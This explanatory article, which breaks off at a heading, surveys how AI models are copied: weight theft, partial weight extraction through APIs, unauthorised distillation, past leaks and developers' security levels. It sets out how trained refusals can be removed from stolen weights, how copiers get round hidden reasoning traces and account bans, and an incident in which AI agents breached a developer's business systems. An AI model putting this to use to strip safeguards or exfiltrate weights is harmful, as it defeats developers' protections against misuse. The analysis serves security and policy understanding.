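# Using extracted or stolen AI models to build competing services or agents without guardrails

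## What can be copied from an AI model, and what does the copier end up with?

Someone who copies an AI model without permission can get its abilities without paying what the developer paid to create them. They can steal the file that contains the trained model, train a new model on the original's answers, or use the original through accounts they have no right to. They can then sell a competing service or run an agent, which is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps instead of only answering. In either case, they need not keep the developer's protections against misuse. How much of the original's abilities and protections they get depends on what they copied.

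### Weights, and using a model without holding it

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

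A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that fits on a few disks. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) argued that a thief who had the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, to use it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), compared with a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Both figures are for older models, but the size of the gap explains why developers focus on protecting the weights.

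The know-how behind a model is a separate asset from its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas the techniques behind them are in code, documents and people's heads. Someone can steal a training technique without access to the model, although access to the weights can also reveal some of the techniques.

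Most frontier developers don't give customers the weights. They sell access through an API, a paid interface that lets a customer's program send text to a model running on the developer's computers and receive text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, but the weights still stay with the developer. Other developers publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads one of these open-weight models lawfully has roughly the same access that a thief would have to a model with secret weights, and much of what researchers know about what that access allows comes from studying open-weight models.

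### Guardrails inside the weights and outside them

A developer can put protections against misuse in two places, and copying treats them very differently.

Developers use demonstrations and human feedback to train a model to refuse harmful requests, then strengthen these trained refusals by constructing attacks on the model and training it to respond properly. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so a copy of the weights includes them. System-level safeguards run on the provider's computers and aren't copied with the weights. They include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), monitoring of how customers behave, identity checks and account bans.

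Two products released in June 2026 show how much a model's behavior can depend on safeguards outside its weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyber defenders. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, while the company described Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would therefore have a model closer to Mythos 5.

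By contrast, OpenAI found that removing a model's system-level cyber guardrails made little difference to how often it carried out advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted security workers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those guardrails, called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's test, the ordinary model completed 1.5% of the requests and Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model for more specialised security work, completed 95.0%. The refusals on these requests were therefore very probably trained into the ordinary model's weights. This doesn't mean the system-level guardrails are useless, since both layers may stop the same request, and the test does not measure how hard the trained refusals would be to remove.

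Some protections depend on both the model's weights and the provider's systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a refusal boundary that the company trained into the model but that becomes stricter for users it has flagged as high-risk. Anyone running Astra's weights on their own machines would never be flagged, so the stricter boundary would not apply. Other protections depend entirely on the provider seeing the traffic. OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

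### Four things a copier can hold

| What the copier holds | What it can do | What the copier still needs | Guardrails that come with it | Can the developer cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Everything the original model can do, in private, and open to alteration | Computing power to run it, and the architecture | Trained refusals, until the holder trains them away; no system-level safeguards | No |
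| Partial reconstruction of the weights | Nothing on its own; gives away part of the design and may help later attacks | The rest of the weights | None in working form | The developer can close the leak but cannot take the numbers back |
| Behavioural copy (a different model trained to imitate the original's outputs) | Similar work on the tasks the copier chose to imitate | A base model, computing power, and access to the original while collecting answers | Whatever refusals the base model and the collected answers contain; no system-level safeguards | Only while the copier is still collecting |
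| Borrowed access through someone else's account | Whatever the original service allows | Continued access | Both layers, apart from the identity checks that the copier has got around | Yes, account by account, until the copier finds another |

Someone who copies a model's full weights gains the most, because they can change the model as well as run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people with stolen weights could strip the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that keep a known company careful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes safeguards on released weights as "relatively easy to remove" and the spread of risk as irreversible. Both judgements are based mainly on open-weight models, but safeguards can be removed from stolen weights in the same way.

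A partial reconstruction gives the copier much less than a full copy of the model. Model extraction means rebuilding a model's behaviour, or part of its weights, by sending it queries. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying what a model does from recovering its components. Its example of a recovered component is a language model's embedding projection layer, which links the model's internal numbers to its vocabulary. That layer cannot answer questions by itself, so a rival who wants a product to sell gains little from it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, see the danger in further attacks, which are easier for someone who knows a model's internals.

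Most of the commercial dispute concerns the behavioural copy. The copier collects answers from the original and uses them to train another model, usually one that already exists. This base model already has general competence, so the copier may not need many answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. The copier can also target particular abilities, which *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a separate category of attack. A company that sells a coding assistant, for example, could copy only the original's coding ability. Because the method needs an existing model to learn from, it cannot by itself push beyond the best models, and a copier who relies on it must collect more answers whenever the original improves.

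Banning the copier's accounts stops the collecting. It does nothing to a model that the copier has already trained.

Strictly speaking, borrowed access involves no copying. The user gets the real model at full capability, with its refusals and classifiers still working, and the developer can still shut off access. Anthropic did so on 12 June 2026, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US government export-control directive. A reseller's customers would have lost access too, while a stolen copy of the weights would have kept running. Cutting off particular users is harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who replace each banned account with a new one, including a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Anthropic, such networks also carry the traffic of companies collecting answers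 to train their own models, so the same accounts can be used for both resale and distillation.

### The first extractions

The idea of copying a model by querying it predates chatbots. In 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms such as BigML were selling online prediction services. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and other people could query the model, sometimes for a fee. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set out to rebuild such models from their answers alone. They trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, attacked those instead of other customers' models, and reported their findings to the affected companies.

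Copying the two Amazon models took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the first attack lasted 70 seconds. The two BigML models took 1,150 and 4,013 queries, and the longest attack lasted about 35 minutes. Each of the four copies agreed with its original on every input the researchers tested.

The Amazon models were logistic regressions, which are simple enough to show why this worked. In the basic yes-or-no case, such a model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

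$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The services returned that probability along with the answer. Each reply can be rearranged into a linear equation, $w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in which only the $d$ weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are unknown. With $d + 1$ suitable queries, the copier has as many equations as unknowns and can solve them with school algebra. Hiding the probabilities and returning only the answer slowed extraction, by up to a hundred times for some types of model, but did not prevent it.

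Exact recovery of this kind has not been extended to a whole frontier model, whose weights fill terabytes. Tramèr and colleagues also noted an economic problem: a service that recovers its training costs by charging per query is in trouble once copying the model costs less than continuing to pay for it. That was true of a model that sorted customers into good and bad credit risks, and AI developers make roughly the same complaint ten years later.

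### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can resemble its original in two ways, and how hard the copying is depends on which one the copier wants. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) calls them accuracy and fidelity. Suppose $f(x)$ is the original's answer to a question $x$, $\hat{f}(x)$ is the copy's answer, and $y$ is the correct one. Accuracy is the share of questions on which $\hat{f}(x) = y$. Fidelity is the share on which $\hat{f}(x) = f(x)$, including questions the original gets wrong.

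Suppose the original model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A copy that reproduces all 100 answers, including the ten errors, has perfect fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that corrects five of those errors and otherwise agrees with the original has 95% fidelity and 95% accuracy, which makes it the better product even though it is less faithful.

Jagielski and Papernot tie each goal to a motive. Someone who wants to stop paying for the API cares about accuracy, while someone who wants to study the original to attack it cares about fidelity, because a weakness found in the copy is useful only if the original shares it. RAND's *Model Extraction* guide describes this second use as a safe "training range" where attackers can practise before moving to the real target.

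Fidelity is also far harder to get. Jagielski and Papernot tested how closely a copier could imitate a model if they knew its architecture, its training method and all of its training data. They ran the same training process twice and still got different models, because training starts from random values, takes the data in random order and runs on chips whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. If the developer cannot reproduce its own model exactly, a rival working from answers alone cannot do so by training either. Calculating the weights directly works better on small networks. Jagielski, Papernot and their co-authors recovered exact equivalents of two-layer networks that way, and Jagielski, Nicholas Carlini and Ilya Mironov then extended the technique to deeper ones.

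A copy that is as accurate as the original but makes different errors is good enough for a business rival, because customers pay for code that runs and summaries that are right, and they will not notice that the errors differ. Many chatbot requests have no single correct answer, so "accuracy" there has to mean something like being as useful to paying customers, but the same commercial reasoning applies. This is a problem for safety, because refusals are part of the original's exact behaviour, and a copier who wants useful answers has no particular reason to reproduce them. Anthropic says that models copied from its own without permission are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". That is plausible for the same reason, but the company published no test of it alongside the claim.

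### When distillation is legitimate

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. There is nothing suspect about the technique itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same post in which it accuses three competitors of abusing it. Frontier developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for example, trained smaller models on the step-by-step reasoning of its R1 model. A developer can also permit others to distil its models, for instance in the licence for an open-weight model, though these licences differ considerably in what they allow.

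The dispute is over authorisation, which a copier can lack in more than one way. Anthropic's terms of service bar customers from using its Claude models to develop competing ones, according to company documentation quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic also does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A customer in London who trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers, using their own paid account, breaks only the first rule, while someone in Shanghai who edits spreadsheets with Claude through a reseller breaks only the second. Unauthorised distillation covers training on a teacher model's outputs in breach of either rule, and the most serious accusations allege breaches of both.

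Individual requests show little sign of unauthorised distillation. In Anthropic's example of a prompt used for it, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, as many honest customers might. Anthropic says it became suspicious only because variations of that request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

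## What could someone do with stolen model weights?

Someone who steals a model's full weights has the most complete copy of it, which they can alter and the developer cannot shut off. Given the same input and settings, the copy computes the same answers as the original, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

A thief who runs a stolen model on their own machines can also read its full reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, which many providers hide from paying customers or show only in summary. The thief could collect answers and traces without a provider's usage limits, train a second model on them, and sell that model, whose weights would not match the stolen file. Nobody has publicly documented a case of this.

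### What a thief still lacks

Stealing the weights removes the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it. Suppose a developer spends $F$ on training, sells $N$ million tokens, and pays $c$ for the computing behind each million. To break even, it must charge an average of at least

$$c + \frac{F}{N}$$

per million tokens, while the thief has to cover only their own computing. If training cost \$500 million and the developer sells 100 trillion tokens, $F/N$ is \$5. The thief can then undercut the developer as long as their computing costs less than \$5 per million tokens more than the developer's. If the developer sells ten times as many tokens, that margin shrinks to 50 cents, and a large provider probably runs its model more efficiently than a thief would. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out research and staff, but they suggest that a thief's price advantage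 is smallest against the most popular models.

A stolen model also goes out of date. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. In a text ranking by the evaluator Arena, K3 placed above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier. To keep up, someone who had stolen Opus 4.8 would have needed to steal its successor too, or to improve the model themselves, which takes training know-how that the weights don't contain.

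A commercial service also needs software to spread the model over many chips, schedule requests and connect it to search and other tools. Much of this software has open-source versions, so a competent team would lose time but probably wouldn't have to give up.

Finding customers is harder. A known company that sold a stolen model would risk lawsuits and prosecution, and its business customers would want to know where the model came from. The stolen model would also compete with models that anyone can legally download. Moonshot said it would publish K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and a company that can get a near-frontier model for free has little reason to buy a stolen one. The commercial value of stolen weights therefore depends on how far the best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones. An intelligence service or criminal group that wants an agent for its own use doesn't need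 customers.

### The cost of running a very large model

K3 is a convenient example of size. According to Moonshot, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights. Developers often store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory, at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits each, and with 8 bits to a byte, the weights take up

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

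or 1.4 terabytes. An AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs such models, commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory. Dividing 1,400 by 80 gives 17.5, so the weights alone fill 18 accelerators. At 16 bits per parameter they would fill 70.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the text's length and the number of users. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 accelerators. That leaves about half a terabyte of working memory. At an assumed rent of \$3 per accelerator per hour, the three servers would cost \$72 an hour, or about \$630,000 a year.

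This rules out a hobbyist with a gaming computer, whose graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes. Keeping most of the model on disk would make it answer far too slowly to be much use. A mid-sized company, a well-funded criminal group or a state could still run the model. A small group that needs it only briefly might also manage, since 48 hours on the three servers would cost about \$3,500. The group's main difficulty might be finding a cloud company that would rent it the servers without asking questions.

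Three servers can handle only a limited number of people at once, and a public service that rivaled a major chatbot would need thousands of accelerators. The cost of hardware is therefore a much bigger obstacle to building a competing service than to running a few agents in private.

### What happened after real leaks

Three leaks between 2022 and 2024 show who picks up a model once its weights are loose.

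**NovelAI (2022).** NovelAI, a company that sells AI story-writing and image tools, launched an anime image generator in early October 2022. Within days an intruder had broken into its code repositories, and its software and image model were circulating on the forum 4chan. The model was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, so hobbyists already had programs that could run it. They used it at home without paying and blended its weights into other models. Many users believe Anything V3, a popular anime model, is one of these blends. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, banned the developer of a widely used interface from its online community for allegedly using the leaked code, which the developer disputed. NovelAI announced the breach, kept its service running and had released two newer image models by the end of 2023.

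**LLaMA (2023).** In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. Georgi Gerganov soon published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller models on a laptop, and hobbyists began to share fine-tuned versions, including some made to answer any request. In June 2023 *The Washington Post* reported on an anonymous developer who had built a sexual role-play chatbot on LLaMA. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights or helped people download them, but it kept supplying researchers. In July 2023 it published a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

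Companies that wanted a LLaMA-like product generally did not build openly on the leaked files. The AI company Together led the RedPajama project to reproduce LLaMA's training data, and MosaicML trained a model of similar size that it advertised as free for commercial use. Both spent considerable money on this even though the leaked files were available to download that spring. This supports the view that established businesses avoid models with a tainted origin, though it doesn't cover businesses that hid what they were using.

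In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Testers noticed that it performed unusually well and resembled the models of Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, built by further training Llama 2. The leaked file was compressed and watermarked. Hobbyists converted it back into a form they could fine-tune, and made larger models and role-play models from it. Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the poster consider attribution, but did not demand the model's removal. A month later, Mistral began selling a stronger model, Mistral Large.

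RAND cites these last two leaks as evidence that a developer can permanently lose control of a leading model's weights, though it treats only one as a clear case. Meta and Mistral had given the files to outsiders, and someone passed them on, so neither leak depended on a break-in.

None of the three developers collapsed, and no major competitor is known to have grown out of the leaked files. These outcomes are a poor guide to what would follow a frontier leak today. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each take up about 33 gigabytes, roughly a fortieth of the 1.4 terabytes in the K3 example. Hobbyists could run it and had good reason to talk about it. A stolen model the size of K3 would be most useful to organisations with servers, which would have good reason to keep their use of it secret. The older models were also much less capable of harm.

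### How well developers protect their weights

RAND set out five security levels for model weights in 2024, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined each level by the attackers a system at that level should usually be able to stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Some of the measures that the level adds |
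|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
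| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, tight limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 is meant to make a file this large slow to steal. If data could leave the storage system at no more than one megabyte per second, copying 1.4 terabytes would take 16 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

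They disagreed about the top of the scale too. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has set out a first version of detailed requirements for that level, including for data centres, but somebody still has to build a data centre that meets them.

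There is little public evidence of how well the leading developers protect their weights, and most of it comes from the developers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced security measures meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. That is close to RAND's SL3 without the hardest insider cases, but it is the company's own description of its aims and is now well over a year old. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities, but these recommendations don't show what protection is in place. Probably no developer could reliably stop a leading state that made stealing that developer's weights a top priority.

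### Two security incidents in October 2026

Two recent incidents at leading developers are relevant to how a theft of weights might begin, though neither is reported to have involved one.

In the first case, the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of an OpenAI employee on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), the employee was an engineer who had joined in July 2025. OpenAI found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives discussed topics including unreleased research. The company reported no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese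 outlet Ifeng reported in November that OpenAI had dismissed the engineer, who pleaded not guilty.

A microphone can pick up research ideas, but it cannot copy terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a person can give away some of these ideas in a brief conversation. If the charge is true, the case also illustrates that people inside the organisation are a significant source of risk, as RAND's experts generally agreed.

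In the second incident, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reported that the agents reached information in sales, human resources and IT systems, including pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said the agents had not reached its weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

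An attacker who breaks into a personnel database is still far from getting the weights if the company keeps the two well separated. But the attacker could use stolen messages to work out who has access to the weights and how to deceive them. If AI agents can find a way in within 12 hours, attackers with modest skills may also be able to attempt more than RAND assumed in 2024.

By early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, but eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes distillation, not weight theft. The best-known US criminal case over stolen AI secrets, against a former Google engineer, concerned chips and data-centre software. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak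 evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions that are both advanced and long-running go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Rebuilding weights through an API

Someone could copy a model without breaking in if they could work out its weights from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for a small part of two commercial OpenAI models, using only the kind of access that customers had. They recovered the embedding projection, the final layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

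Researchers extracted a full layer of a model called ada for about \$4 in queries, and of one called babbage for \$12. They also learned each model's width, which is how many numbers it uses internally to represent a position in the text. The width was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and it gives a rough idea of a model's total size. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, the researchers recovered the width for \$200 and \$800 but did not publish it, at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost about \$2,000 for one version and \$8,000 for the other, but did not do so, to protect the weights.

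OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. These defences also limited some legitimate uses, such as steering a model towards or away from particular words, because the attack relied on the same features.

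The recovered layer is a very small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model, for example, the width is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the layer contains about 262 million numbers out of 65 billion, or 0.4%. Even those numbers are not quite the originals. If $W$ is the true layer, the attack yields

$$\tilde{W} = W G,$$

where $G$ is a square table of numbers that the attacker doesn't know. The result contains the right information in scrambled coordinates.

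Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond a single layer. The last layer is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds, but the calculations beneath it include non-linear steps that are much harder to work backwards through. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes further, concluding that the obstacle is "not a missing trick" but comes from what the outputs reveal about the deeper layers. Neither paper proves that every method must fail. Carlini and colleagues also left open whether attacks like theirs are any more dangerous to developers than distillation.

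## How close to the original does a model trained on its outputs come?

Distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher without recovering any of the teacher's weights. A student trained on enough of the teacher's reasoning can score within ten percentage points of the teacher on maths and science tests. It learns much less about facts that the copier never asked the teacher about. People in the field disagree about how much distillation has helped the large commercial rivals, and nobody has published a measurement.

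### How the training works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one, usually a likely one.

A copier who distils through an API sends the teacher a large set of questions and stores its answers. They then give the student a question together with the first part of the teacher's answer, and check what probability the student gives to the token that the teacher wrote next. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability, and does the same for every token of every answer. For a question $x$ and a teacher's answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, the aim is to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

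$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities the student gives. If the answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61 = 2.41. If training raises the last probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 1.31. Developers use the same formula when they fine-tune a model on text by human experts.

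Distillation used to mean something narrower. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a method in which the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, as the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* explains. If $q_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ at step $t$, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} q_t(v) \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

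Suppose the teacher gives "good" a 40% chance of following "The film was", "funny" 35% and "dull" 5%. The 2015 method gives the student these probabilities and those of every other token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. If an API returns only the text, the copier might see "good" but can't tell that "funny" was almost as likely. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original method therefore can't be used on models behind an API.

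The copier can make up part of the loss by asking the same question many times, because the frequency of each word in the answers approaches the probability the teacher gives it. This takes more queries but fewer distinct questions. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025), a project to build public training data for reasoning, found that collecting up to 16 answers per question worked about as well as collecting single answers to more questions, and sometimes better.

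### What a teacher can supply

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives it most of its knowledge. Midtraining continues this on more carefully chosen material, and supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can use material from a rival's model at several of these stages, with different material at each.

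Finished answers are mainly useful in supervised fine-tuning, where they show the student model how to follow instructions and what a good response looks like. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

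Reasoning traces give the student far more to learn from than final answers do. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the trace can run to thousands of tokens and include the choice of method, the arithmetic and the checking. Traces are useful in midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, and they also prepare the student for reinforcement learning. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same score, so reinforcement learning has no better one to favour. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a batch of 16 attempts. If training on copied traces raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%.

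This makes traces valuable to copiers, and many providers hide them. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that copiers get around this restriction, and that the data would be very hard to train on without the traces. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that student models still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models show instead of full traces.

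A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, usually against a list of criteria. In an Interconnects podcast, Lambert argues that frontier models are too expensive and slow for this, because a large training run can involve tens of millions of attempts. Cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. If 30 million attempts average 20,000 tokens, the grader has to read 600 billion tokens, which costs \$6 million at an assumed \$10 per million tokens. A company training a near-frontier model could probably afford that. Keeping the grading secret would be harder, since 600 billion tokens is more than Lambert's highest estimate for all the traffic that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developers Moonshot and MiniMax. A copier could instead collect far fewer grades and use them to train its own grader.

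Lambert thinks good tasks are often harder to get than good answers, and a model can write tasks too. Guha and colleagues compared sources of maths questions, using the same teacher to answer them all. Students averaged 58.8 on maths tests after training on the best model-written set of questions, and 58.5 after training on the best human-written set. Tasks for reinforcement learning also need a way to check each attempt, such as a program that runs the student's code. Once the copier has these tasks and checks, the student can keep practising after the copier loses access to the teacher.

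### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts to distil ChatGPT mostly copied its style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output from public sources. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 paid raters judged roughly 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

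On standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, while the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A larger base model improved the test scores much more than additional ChatGPT text did.

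This result is a poor guide to what a well-funded copier could do now. The base models were weak, the training data were mostly ordinary conversations, and the training included no reinforcement learning afterward. Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work much better for a copier whose base model was as good as the target's. Today's larger rivals are much closer to having such a base model than hobbyists were in 2023.

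Training on reasoning traces has produced much larger gains. After more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose the data, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 1.2 million examples, without reinforcement learning. The questions covered maths, code and science, and the traces and answers came from QwQ-32B, a larger open-weight model. The small model's average score over 12 tests rose from 24.0 to 55.3, and its score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students, rose from 8.0 to 53.3.

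DeepSeek trained several Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, or roughly 4 billion tokens, so these distilled models can be compared directly with the original. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares their scores with R1's on two maths tests, AIME and the broader MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

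| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA, while the 1.5B student reached 36% and 47%. On MATH, where R1's score is close to the maximum, the 7B student looks nearly as good as the 32B one, so an easy test can make a copy seem closer to the original than it is. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but less well in general, particularly on questions that depend on recalling facts.

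Epoch AI says these student models were trained with access to R1's full probabilities, whereas Guha and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on text. Guha and colleagues are probably right, since DeepSeek's training set consisted of written examples. In that case, an outsider with the same examples could have trained the models the same way.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues trained better models on QwQ-32B's outputs than on R1's, even though R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance questions. Discarding answers that seemed wrong didn't improve the trained models either. In the Interconnects podcast, Lambert says that many researchers have since tried newer and stronger teachers but failed to improve on QwQ-32B, and that nobody knows why. A copier may therefore gain little from using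 the newest closed model, and may do as well with an open-weight one whose licence allows it.

### What the student never sees

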